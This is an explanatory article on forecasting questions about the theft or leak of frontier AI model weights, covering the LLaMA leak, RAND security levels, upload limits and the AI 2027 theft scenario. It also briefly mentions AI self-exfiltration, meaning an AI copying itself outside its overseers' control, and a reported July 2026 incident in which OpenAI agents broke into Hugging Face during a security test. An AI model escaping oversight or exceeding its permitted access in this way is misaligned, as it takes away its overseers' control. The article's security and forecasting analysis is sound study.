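# Metaculus questions on the theft or leak of frontier AI model weights

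## What the questions ask and what forecasters have answered

Metaculus is a public website where people forecast future events by assigning them probabilities. Since May 2022, it has hosted at least four questions on whether someone will steal or leak the weights of a leading AI model, which are the learned numbers that make up the trained model. One of these questions and part of another have resolved NO. The rest have deadlines between the end of 2026 and the end of 2039.

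### Weights and why a copy is enough

A current AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model gives good answers. RAND, an American research institute, considers a model's core capabilities to lie in these weights. The software needed to run them is fairly ordinary by comparison.

A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, so anyone who has it and enough suitable chips can run the same model as the developer without having paid to train it. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, of RAND, says the weights bring together many of the costly ingredients of training, and he cites an estimate of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The developer still has its own copy after a theft, so nothing may appear to be missing.

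Whoever obtains the weights can also keep training the model. *Security*, a talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as worse than the loss of intellectual property, because a thief can remove the safety training that a developer adds before release. The developer also loses control over who uses the model, since closing a customer's account has no effect on copies that have already spread. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly.

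A leak makes weights available without the developer's permission, often through someone who had legitimate access. In a theft, an outsider, or an insider working for one, takes the weights and may never publish them. Exfiltration is any unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's computers, including by an AI system. These terms do not apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights themselves, or to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers and so copies some of that model's abilities without obtaining its weights. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, though the questions differ on which companies count.

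### How a Metaculus question works

Every question has resolution criteria, written rules that determine whether it resolves as YES or NO. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract. The accompanying background text informs forecasters but normally doesn't affect the resolution. Only the site's administrators can resolve a question. If the facts remain unclear, for example because news reports conflict, they resolve it as Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them, they annul it. Nobody receives a score in either case. Metaculus also warns that a heavy burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve as NO, and a secret theft would be hard to prove.

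Forecasters enter probabilities directly rather than placing bets. The site combines these into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The rationale is that individual errors tend to cancel out, provided the group does not share a bias. A question can also contain several sub-questions on one page. Each has its own forecast and resolution, and forecasters can skip any of them.

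For scoring, the simplest measure is the baseline score, which compares a forecast with a coin toss. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formula for a yes-or-no question. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, the score is

100 × (log₂ p + 1)

A forecast of 50% scores 0, and complete certainty in the right answer would score 100. Putting 99% on the wrong answer scores −564. The site averages the score over the whole time the question is open and counts the time before a forecaster's first entry as zero.

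### The four questions on Metaculus

The oldest question, Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available…* (2022), number 10874, was about a leak or hack by 2023. The model was OPT-175B, a language model that Meta had announced the week the question opened and was offering to researchers on request. The question was open from 5 May 2022 to 1 January 2023 and drew 57 forecasters. The final community prediction was 1%, and the question resolved NO.

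A forecaster who put 99% on NO throughout would have scored 100 × (log₂ 0.99 + 1), or about 98.5. The community's baseline score was 72.6, the same as for a steady 83% on NO, so its final forecast of a 1% chance of YES can't have been its view all along. A forecast of 50% for the first nine weeks and 1% from then on would have scored about the same. A long stretch with no forecast could also explain the score, but that seems unlikely with 57 people taking part. The individual forecasts were also spread out, with a mean of 3.4% against the median of 1%.

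This question covered only one model over less than eight months. In March 2023, two months after it closed, a different Meta model, LLaMA, leaked. The forecasters were still right about the question Metaculus had asked, but the answer to such a question can depend heavily on which model it names.

Metaculus question 15562, *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated…*, sets a series of model sizes and dates rather than naming a model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is a common measure of a model's size. The thresholds are 10e26 before 2026, 10e28 before 2028, 10e30 before 2032, and 10e32 before both 2036 and 2040. Read literally, "10e26" means 10 × 10²⁶, or 10²⁷, but the question's author may well have meant 10²⁶. This tenfold difference applies at every date and could decide whether a stolen model qualifies.

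The forecasts turned up in June 2026 in a list of similar questions beside Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%, how many…*, a question about computing power and gross world product. The 2026 part had resolved NO. The others stood as follows:

| Before | Training FLOP as written | Forecast, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10e28 | 77.5% |
| 2032 | 10e30 | 72.8% |
| 2036 | 10e32 | 87.7% |
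| 2040 | 10e32 | 99.4% |

Two people made these forecasts, though only one may have made the forecasts on some rows. The 77.5% in the first row is oddly high. For a YES, a developer must train a model a hundred times larger than the 2026 threshold, and someone must then get its weights out, all before 2028. The deadline for the smaller threshold has just passed without a YES. The forecasts may be old, since Metaculus leaves a forecast standing until the forecaster changes or withdraws it, and this question was already open by January 2025.

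The word "exfiltrated" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a thief copies the weights or that an AI system copies itself out. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, uses the term self-exfiltration for an AI copying itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay. It's unclear from the question's title whether that would count. This could matter a great deal for the 2040 row, since a forecaster might expect spies to keep failing but some AI to escape by then.

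Question 30333, *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…*, is the broadest and the closest to what most people would want to know. It covers both theft and leaks at any frontier lab before 1 January 2030. It belongs to *Forecasting AI Futures*, a small user-run series on Metaculus.

Metaculus shows two figures for the question. "Your forecast" stood at 57% in December 2024 and 68% in October 2025, while "Your forecast of Crowd Median" was 65% on both dates. Metaculus lists the question as a group and shows the same figures to visitors who have not logged in, so these labels are almost certainly the titles of two sub-questions, not references to the visitor's own entries. In the first, forecasters estimate how likely the event is, and in the second they predict what the typical forecaster will answer. On that reading, the community's forecast for the event itself was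 68% in October 2025.

Six people had forecast by the first date and seven by the second. With so few forecasters, the median can jump without anybody changing their mind. Suppose the third- and fourth-lowest of the six forecasts were 46% and 68%, which puts the median halfway between them at 57%. If a seventh person then forecast 80%, the median would become 68%. One new forecaster could therefore account for the whole rise from 57% to 68%, though nobody outside Metaculus can tell whether this is what happened, and the recency weights complicate the calculation.

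The most recent question concerns an incident in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Question 45467, Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…*, asks whether those agents exfiltrated any OpenAI model weights. On 9 September 2026 it stood at 7%, with 14 forecasters. On a plain reading of the title, the question would resolve NO if the agents took weights but nobody confirmed it by the end of the year. The 7% is therefore the forecast chance that the agents took weights and that this is confirmed in time, which makes it a weaker guide to whether they took weights at all.

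The three questions still open at these dates had only two, seven and fourteen forecasters. In June 2026, the two main Metaculus questions on when general AI will arrive had about 1,700 and 1,900. Related security questions also drew more forecasters. One asked whether the United States would pass a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030, and 59 forecasters put the probability at 85%. Another, *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed to…*, by dschwarz and will_aldred, had 63 forecasters and stood at 5% in October 2024. It covered the theft of any valuable intellectual property through an AI cyberattack before 2025, so AI was the means of the theft and not necessarily its target.

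### Theft by a state, and two markets on Manifold

Searches turn up no Metaculus question on the theft of weights by a government. Two of the site's series would suit one. The first is based on AI 2027, the scenario in which China steals a leading American model called Agent-2. ChristianWilliams (2025) explained in *Forecast AI 2027* that Metaculus launched the series in June 2025 to test the scenario's claims about AI capabilities, the race between the two countries and government oversight. He also invited readers to suggest questions on anything the series had missed. By July 2026 Metaculus listed 16 questions in it. The second series, Metaculus' *Situational Awareness* (2024), is named after Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay on the coming decade of AI. It began with seven questions and listed four by July 2026.

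Manifold, a play-money prediction market, comes closer. Its users buy YES or NO with a currency called mana, and the price serves as the probability. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* is about a cyberattack before 2027. For a YES, Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic must disclose that it suffered an attack after the market opened and that it believes the attackers stole the weights of at least one proprietary model. A government accusation alone would not be enough, nor would a leak by someone authorized to have the weights.

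In May 2026 this market stood at 41%, with 36 traders. Small bets could move it. A single NO bet of 78 mana had lowered the price from 43.3% to 39.6%, at a time when Manifold was offering new users 1,000 mana. An automated account placed that bet, with an estimate of 18%. Another automated bet, placed when the price was about 54%, came with an estimate of roughly 25%. The explanation given with it was that an attack must succeed, the stolen material must include weights, and the company must then announce the theft. The market had by then run for two and a half years without a documented weight theft at a major lab. The bots' lower estimates look better argued than the price, which on this evidence mostly reflects how few people have traded against it.

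Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a…* runs to 2030 and has by far the most detailed criteria of the questions here. The thief must have a Russian connection and show the skill of an advanced hacking group. The victim must have annual revenue above $500 million, and the stolen model must have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is the lower reading of the first threshold in question 15562. As of 2025, the market's creator thought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were likely to qualify. An unfinished model counts if training was at least 70% complete, but stolen code or training data does not count. The attribution can come from a Western intelligence agency or the victim's home government, or from the victim or a large security firm if a major news outlet corroborates it. Investigative reporting alone can also suffice,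 but it must meet a higher standard of evidence. A denial by the victim counts heavily against a YES resolution.

In December 2025 that market stood at 50%, with only three traders. Metaculus question 30333, which also runs to the start of 2030, stood at 68%. Judging by the titles, nearly any theft that satisfied the Manifold market would also satisfy the Metaculus question. If both numbers were right, about three in four futures with any theft or leak (50 divided by 68) would include a Russian theft of a very large model that was detected and publicly attributed to Russia. That is hard to believe, since China, ordinary criminals and careless employees could also be responsible for a theft or leak. The 50% is probably not much of a forecast, because Manifold markets commonly open at 50% and three traders may never have moved it far.

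## Which leaks have happened and whether they would count

The best-known leak of model weights is that of LLaMA, a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. The models have 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for a copy under a noncommercial licence, and Meta would decide case by case. Within about a week, the weights had leaked and anyone could download them. Russia was not involved and, as far as anyone can tell, neither was a hacker.

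### How LLaMA got out

On 3 March, somebody posted a torrent of the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrent users download files from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* quotes an engineer, Matthew Di Ferrante, who compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched. Meta wouldn't discuss where the files had come from, saying only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* notes that Meta did not deny the leak.

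The best evidence about the source comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher. In an interview transcript he posted under the name shawwn (Presser, 2023), he says he began downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files he already had. One contained the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, which Presser used to download LLaMA from Meta at 220 megabytes a second. At two bytes per parameter, all four models come to about 236 gigabytes, which would take 18 minutes at that speed. This fits his recollection of having them within half an hour.

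He told others about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Ninety minutes later he had put a complete copy on another company's servers.

The link makes an approved recipient by far the most likely leaker. Presser thought that Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its records, but Meta doesn't seem to have named anyone. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers who write about exaggerated claims about AI, were not surprised by the leak. They wrote in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023) that thousands of people had access to the model, so it was very likely that at least one would want to leak it.

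On 20 March, a copyright notice from Meta (2023) led GitHub, a code-sharing site, to act against 403 repositories, an original and its copies. By then the torrent had been circulating for more than two weeks, and a notice to a website could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

Early users of the leaked model complained of poor output. Presser soon traced this to Meta's sample code, which made the choice of words too random and did nothing to stop the model repeating itself. After fixing both problems, he judged LLaMA very close to GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Others tried using the leaked model to write messages on the dating app Tinder.

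Stanford researchers built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, but withheld its weights while they talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted the irony that careful researchers would respect Meta's copyright while bad actors used the leaked copy.

In July 2023, Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for general download. Meta had trained these models on more data and added safety measures, according to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025). The leak may have sped up the change to general release, which Meta was already inclined to make. Meta had presented even the earlier, restricted release as part of a commitment to open science, and Fortune (2023) reported days after the leak that the company would not give up its open research practices.

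### What people feared and what is known of the harm

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said Meta had ended up with the worst of both arrangements, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried more about the trend, because nobody knew everything such models could do and each one in wide circulation gave people another chance to find a dangerous ability.

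In a June 2023 letter to Mark Zuckerberg, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread. They reported that LLaMA wrote a note from someone pretending to be the recipient's son and asking for money to get out of trouble, while ChatGPT refused. They also asked how many researchers had received the weights, and whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own computers and letting researchers send it queries. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science. Experts told VentureBeat that the letter was a threat to open-source AI.

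Defenders of openness had several answers. Di Ferrante thought open models would prevent a monopoly by OpenAI and a few others, and the senators themselves granted that concentration was a risk. Presser expected the benefits to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one but gave no calculation. Kapoor and Narayanan had the better argument. They wrote that lies and spam were already easy to produce, and that a spammer's real difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for a scam. They knew of no documented malicious use of slightly weaker models, apart from a research study, though such models had been public for years. They proposed treating the leak as a test and rethinking the risk if the next few months brought no reports of malicious use.

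Three months later, the senators' letter cited two uses of LLaMA: the Tinder experiment and Alpaca, which Stanford had taken offline after it gave false and troubling answers. The senators wanted to show that the release was reckless and would surely have mentioned a fraud or a cyberattack if they had known of one, so this counts in favour of Kapoor and Narayanan.

It isn't conclusive, however, because a person who runs LLaMA at home leaves no record with Meta. When a colleague asked whether malicious users might be harder to catch, Kapoor and Narayanan replied that software can recognise machine-written text fairly well in bulk. Such software might reveal a large amount of AI spam, but it would not show that LLaMA had written it.

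Stella Biderman, who directed the AI research group EleutherAI, identified a more certain harm. She told The Verge that the leak would damage trust between companies and academics, making companies less willing to share their models with them.

### Would the LLaMA leak count?

The LLaMA leak would easily satisfy wording like that of Metaculus question 30333, which covers theft or leaks of "any AI system developed by a frontier AI lab". Manifold's question about Russian theft lists Meta as a likely frontier developer. The model was also close to the best of its time. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the 65-billion-parameter version was competitive with Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. But the Metaculus question's title depends only on who developed the model, so an old or minor model from Meta would also count.

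A threshold on training compute gives the opposite answer. The usual estimate multiplies three numbers: 6, the number of parameters, and the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is there because the model does about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition, and training needs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Meta trained LLaMA-65B on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the total is

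6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP

A threshold of 10²⁶ is about 180 times higher. If "10e26" in Metaculus question 15562 is read literally, the threshold is 10²⁷, which is about 1,800 times higher.

No leak before 2025 could have met the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that the first model above it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. It projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ therefore becomes less restrictive over time, although the threshold in question 15562 rises in steps up to the 2036 date and then stays level.

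Question 15562 also uses the word "exfiltrated", which is hard to apply to LLaMA. The leaker had permission to download the weights and broke the rules only by passing them on. Presser had no such permission when he used the leaker's link to copy the model from Meta's computers. On a strict reading, the exfiltration may have been Presser's download rather than the leak that made it possible. Manifold's Russian question avoids some of this ambiguity by excluding weights obtained legitimately, for instance under a licence.

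### Four other cases

| Case | Who let the weights out | Developer's response | From a frontier lab? | Above 10²⁶ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI image model, October 2022 | An intruder | Confirmed a breach | No | No |
| "Miqu", January 2024 | A customer's employee | Confirmed the leak | Arguable | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Unclear | Apparently none | Yes | No |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Perhaps nobody | Mentioned leaked "details" | Yes | Almost certainly not |

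NovelAI is a small company that sells AI-written stories and anime-style pictures. An intruder got into its code repositories in October 2022, and its image model was soon circulating online. This is the only clear theft by an outsider among these cases. Metaculus' question on OPT-175B was open at the time, but the theft didn't count because the question covered only that Meta model. It wouldn't count for question 30333 either, since nobody would call NovelAI a frontier lab. Its model was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download.

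Miqu is harder to classify. A language model under that name appeared on 4chan in January 2024, and users guessed that it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this, and VentureBeat quotes him as blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He called it an old model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2, but The Decoder reported that it beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. RAND cites press reports on Miqu and LLaMA when it discusses leaks of leading models.

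Manifold's Russian question requires annual revenue above $500 million and does not list Mistral among the likely frontier developers. If a question says only "frontier AI lab", people could argue over whether Mistral counts. The leaked copy was also quantised, meaning its numbers had been rounded to make the file smaller, so strictly speaking these were not the weights Mistral had trained. Resolving a question as NO on that ground would be perverse, since the copy worked about as well as Mistral's best models, but written criteria should say that quantised copies count.

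The Llama 3.1 case involved a stronger model. In July 2024, a day before Meta published the model, a torrent that appeared to contain the 405-billion-parameter version was posted on 4chan. It is not clear who posted it. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks the model second of the 67 Epoch was tracking at the time of release, so it was a frontier model by any ordinary standard. But it falls short of the compute threshold, which is 2.6 times Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Llama Llama-3-405B?*.

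RAND observes that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once its developer has made it public. The torrent only gave the people who downloaded it access to the model a day before its public release.

### Has gpt-oss already settled the question that runs to 2030?

Forecasters on question 30333 evidently didn't count leaks from before it opened. LLaMA's leak happened "before January 1, 2030", so if past leaks counted, YES would have been certain from the day the question opened. Forecasters put it at 57% in December 2024. That rules out LLaMA, Miqu and Llama 3.1, which all came before the question opened, and leaves only gpt-oss.

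On 1 August 2025, *Leak suggests OpenAIs open-source AI model release is imminent* (Daws, 2025) described deleted repositories and configuration files as evidence that OpenAI would soon release a model of up to 120 billion parameters. A configuration file describes a model's design and contains none of its weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years, on 5 August. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) notes that the company did not release its most valuable technology.

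People online called this a leak of the model itself. On the forum Hacker News, skadamat titled a thread *OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face*, but the first replies corrected "leaks" to "uploads" and "accidentally reveals". OpenAI joked about the episode at the launch with a sample prompt in which a user tells the model that "some details about you have leaked" and asks it to work out part of its own design.

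The evidence shows only that details of gpt-oss got out, probably through OpenAI's own mistake. Someone may have copied the weights before the repositories disappeared, and a literal-minded reader could count that as a leak from a frontier lab and resolve the question as YES. But forecasters gave no sign of thinking the matter was settled. In October 2025, two months after the release, the question was still open and the forecast was 68%, while anyone who believed gpt-oss had decided it should have forecast close to 100%.

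gpt-oss would fall short of the compute threshold in any case. Even if it used all of its 120 billion parameters for every token, it would need about 139 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly nine times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. It uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it would need still more.

### No confirmed theft of a closed frontier model

People with legitimate access have leaked weights at least twice, if Presser's account of LLaMA is right. There is no comparable public case of someone stealing a closed frontier model. In the spring of 2026, hackers took source code and training data from Mistral, but the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) doesn't mention weights. On 9 September 2026, Metaculus' question on the "swarm" of OpenAI agents was still open, and no one had confirmed that the agents had taken any weights.

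## How likely a theft is: the AI 2027 scenario and the debate on lab security

Nobody has confirmed a theft of a closed frontier model, so forecasters have no past rate to use and have to weigh attackers' capabilities against labs' defenses. Most of the debate uses a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

### RAND's five kinds of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It then sorted attacks into five classes by the size of the operation and defined a security level to match each one. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, which come with these rough upper limits:

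| Level needed | Attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with some expertise | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, or insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states, in their standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

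Besides money, states have legal cover and hacking tools they have already paid for, and the most capable states can run SL4-level operations more than 100 times a year. An insider needs hardly any money, because a senior researcher may already have access to the weights.

The higher levels offer less assurance against the attackers they are meant to stop. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system only has to be one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and thought labs would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The measures RAND suggested for SL5 include eight independent layers of security, compared with two for SL3.

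The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and about insiders being a serious risk. They disagreed about whether security measures could stop states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### Dean's version of the scale

Romeo Dean wrote the *Security Forecast* for AI 2027 in April 2025 and needed security levels he could assign dates to. For weights, he defined each level as a 95% chance of stopping the type of attacker it corresponds to from stealing a frontier model in under two months.

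That sounds safer than it is, because attackers can try again. If one attempt every two months has a 5% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in n attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This comes to 26% after a year and 60% after three years, which is about the time left before the deadline of Metaculus question 30333. Real attempts are not independent, since a lab that catches one will improve its defences, and few attackers would keep up such a pace. But the question covers every frontier lab, so a theft from any one of them would be enough.

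Dean thought the labs were far from able to stop a state from stealing their weights. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at security level 2 (SL2) in December 2024 and Google perhaps at level 3. He saw insiders as the main problem because he assumed that around 1,000 employees worked with model weights in their daily research. Some of RAND's experts wanted that number to be in the low tens. According to the talk *Security*, researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, which falls short of even the measures RAND suggests for SL2.

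Dean also drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops, and reports a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most. The result is still compatible with the disagreement among RAND's experts, since even someone who thinks SL3 would stop everyone can expect a theft from a lab at SL2.

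### The theft of Agent-2

In AI 2027, the leading American AI company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent's models are six months behind OpenBrain's. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders consider whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it.

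In the AI 2027 scenario, China waits for a more capable model before stealing OpenBrain's weights. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its research on algorithms, and it keeps the model in-house. China steals the weights in February, when OpenBrain is at about security level 3 (SL3). An AI system that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. Dean's forecast is less optimistic about detection, estimating that the government could take up to a month to find out. Russia also tries to steal the model but starts too late.

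The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has already cut its main AI site off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Meanwhile, DeepCent works to get Agent-2 running efficiently so that it can speed up its own research.

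AI 2027 sets its theft in February 2027, which was early even by its authors' own forecasts. In the scenario, an AI that can do all the coding work of a top lab's best engineer arrives in March 2027. At publication, the authors' median dates for such a system ranged from 2028 to 2030, although each thought 2027 or 2028 was the single most likely year. On a slower schedule, a similar theft could easily come after the 2030 deadline of question 30333.

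### Upload limits

OpenBrain builds Agent-3 within weeks of the theft, and nobody steals it. AI 2027 explains that the file is large, about 10 terabytes, and that OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so a copy would take much longer to get out.

Ten terabytes is 8 × 10¹³ bits, and 60 days is about 5.2 million seconds. A thief who wants the whole file in that time therefore needs

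8 × 10¹³ ÷ 5.2 million ≈ 15 million bits per second

or 15 megabits per second, roughly enough to stream one film in high resolution. If the lab can hold the thief to 10 megabits per second, the theft takes three months. At 1 megabit per second it takes two and a half years. In the scenario, the limits stretch a second theft to more than three months at little cost to OpenBrain's research.

A longer theft also gives the lab more time to notice. If the lab had a 30% chance of catching the thief each month, the thief would have a 34% chance of going uncaught for three months and a 12% chance of going uncaught for six.

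The limits are harder to apply to a model with many customers. At about four bytes per token, 15 megabits per second is nearly half a million tokens of ordinary text every second, and a popular chatbot may need to send far more than that. A limit high enough for those customers could also let a thief get the weights out. A limit is easier to apply to Agent-3 because OpenBrain doesn't sell access to the full model. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, though both sides could be right about different models. Some considered the limits very effective and compatible with normal use, and others thought they would fail while severely harming legitimate users.

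The calculation also depends on the file staying large. A copy a tenth of the size would take nine days to transfer instead of three months, and quantised copies like the leaked Miqu can still work well.

Upload limits do not protect a lab's research secrets, because an employee can memorise a kilobyte of them and carry it out. Dean compares 1 kilobyte of secrets a month with 2 terabytes of weights and calls this a difference of about a million times, but his figures give two billion.

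### Would a state steal only once?

Some readers found it naive to suppose that China, with spies inside OpenBrain for years, would manage only one theft. They added that distillation might give China much of what a second theft would. One of the scenario's authors has called the choice between one theft and more a toss-up. The author stopped at one because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make a second theft harder and slower to prepare, and because China, by then only two or three months behind, would gain less from it.

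Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the scenario before its release, guesses that China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4. He has become less confident in upload limits because developers are moving towards smaller models with more training after the initial stage, and because stronger compression looks possible. He also points out that OpenBrain has only three main models before its security becomes very good in December 2027, so stealing two would mean stealing most of them.

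One theft is enough for the forecasting questions to resolve YES, so a second makes no difference. Greenblatt and AI 2027 both assume the first theft happens. The more important question is whether a lab could be ready before a determined state makes its first serious attempt.

Some people doubt that any lab could. In another online discussion, one participant defined state-proof security as an 80–90% chance that a top-priority Chinese operation fails over two years. This is stricter than Dean's definition, which implies only a 54% chance of lasting that long under constant attack. A commenter who used to work in formal security replied that nobody could protect a file that well while it was in regular use, and didn't expect labs to adopt the necessary isolation anyway. In the commenter's experience, organisations that learn what real protection requires usually refuse, then treat a weaker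 substitute as equivalent. The commenter would rather prepare for the aftermath of a theft, but doubted that labs would do this either, since they would first have to admit that their defences will probably fail.

Jeffrey Ladish was more hopeful in his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He had worked on security at Anthropic and guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. But he took the threat from states seriously. China had stolen plans for the American F-35 fighter, partly through less secure contractors, even though the US government had every reason to protect the plans. Ladish expected that states had already stolen weights and important trade secrets from AI companies.

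Even so, he called this one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, because it requires no new fundamental science. Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people. He cited RAND's estimate that the research needed for SL5 might take five years, and guessed that the work could use a third of a lab's budget. His main worry was that a lab that paid for it would fall behind those that didn't, so he wanted a partnership between government and industry.

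Five years from Ladish's talk is early 2029. In Dean's forecast, the labs go from security level 3 to level 5 in about 12 months, but only with a top-priority government effort and help from superhuman AI. Without both, the five-year estimate seems more reliable, which leaves most of the period before 2030 without protection against a top-priority operation. IFP, a policy institute, published a proposal by RAND report authors for a national sprint towards SL5. A first draft of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for data centres followed in 2026, though a data centre that meets such a standard will take longer.

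### Why a state would want the weights

Stealing model weights may not be very profitable. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a country like Russia couldn't sell access to a stolen model at OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the scale. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but Banerjee is unsure about this too. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, the buyer can get a model that is nearly as good for free.

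A state might still want to remove the safety training and use the model for surveillance or weapons development. Banerjee also sees decent value in a model the lab has not yet released, if it speeds up AI research.

The scenario's numbers allow a rough estimate of that value. Suppose the thief is six months behind, like DeepCent, so that a stolen model stays ahead of anything else it has for six months. If the model multiplies the speed of research on algorithms by m, the thief gains 6 × (m − 1) months of extra progress on algorithms. The authors attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms, so the overall gain is half as large:

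- Agent-1, with m = 1.5, gives 6 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 1.5 months.
- Agent-2, with m = 3, gives 6 × 2 ÷ 2 = 6 months.

Stealing Agent-2 would eliminate the whole lag and stealing Agent-1 only a quarter of it, so a state that expected just one chance to steal a model would have good reason to wait for Agent-2. This is a high estimate of what the thief would gain, because it assumes that the thief's own models don't speed up research at all and that it has enough chips to use the stolen model as well as the lab does.

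A shortage of chips makes finished weights more attractive to a thief, who can skip the training run. But the thief still needs chips to run the model, and running thousands of copies as researchers would take a great many. The lab's methods are easier to steal and also valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A country short of chips has more reason to steal the weights as well than one with plenty, which might be content with the methods.

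If states are waiting for models that greatly speed up research, the lack of a known theft so far is only weak evidence about whether one will happen in 2028 or 2029. But Banerjee suspects that a state might get many chances to steal weights, in which case it has less reason to wait.

### What Anthropic says it can stop

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called ASL-3. It described the security measures as protecting model weights against non-state attackers, and admitted that the first version would almost certainly not be perfect.

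ASL-3 covers fewer attackers than RAND's SL3, with which it is easily confused. That same month, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state, according to its list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. SL3 covers insiders, even a senior member of the research team, so a lab could meet ASL-3 and still lose its weights to someone whom SL3 should stop. One outside critic also thought Anthropic should make clear that it was not trying to stop theft by its major American competitors.

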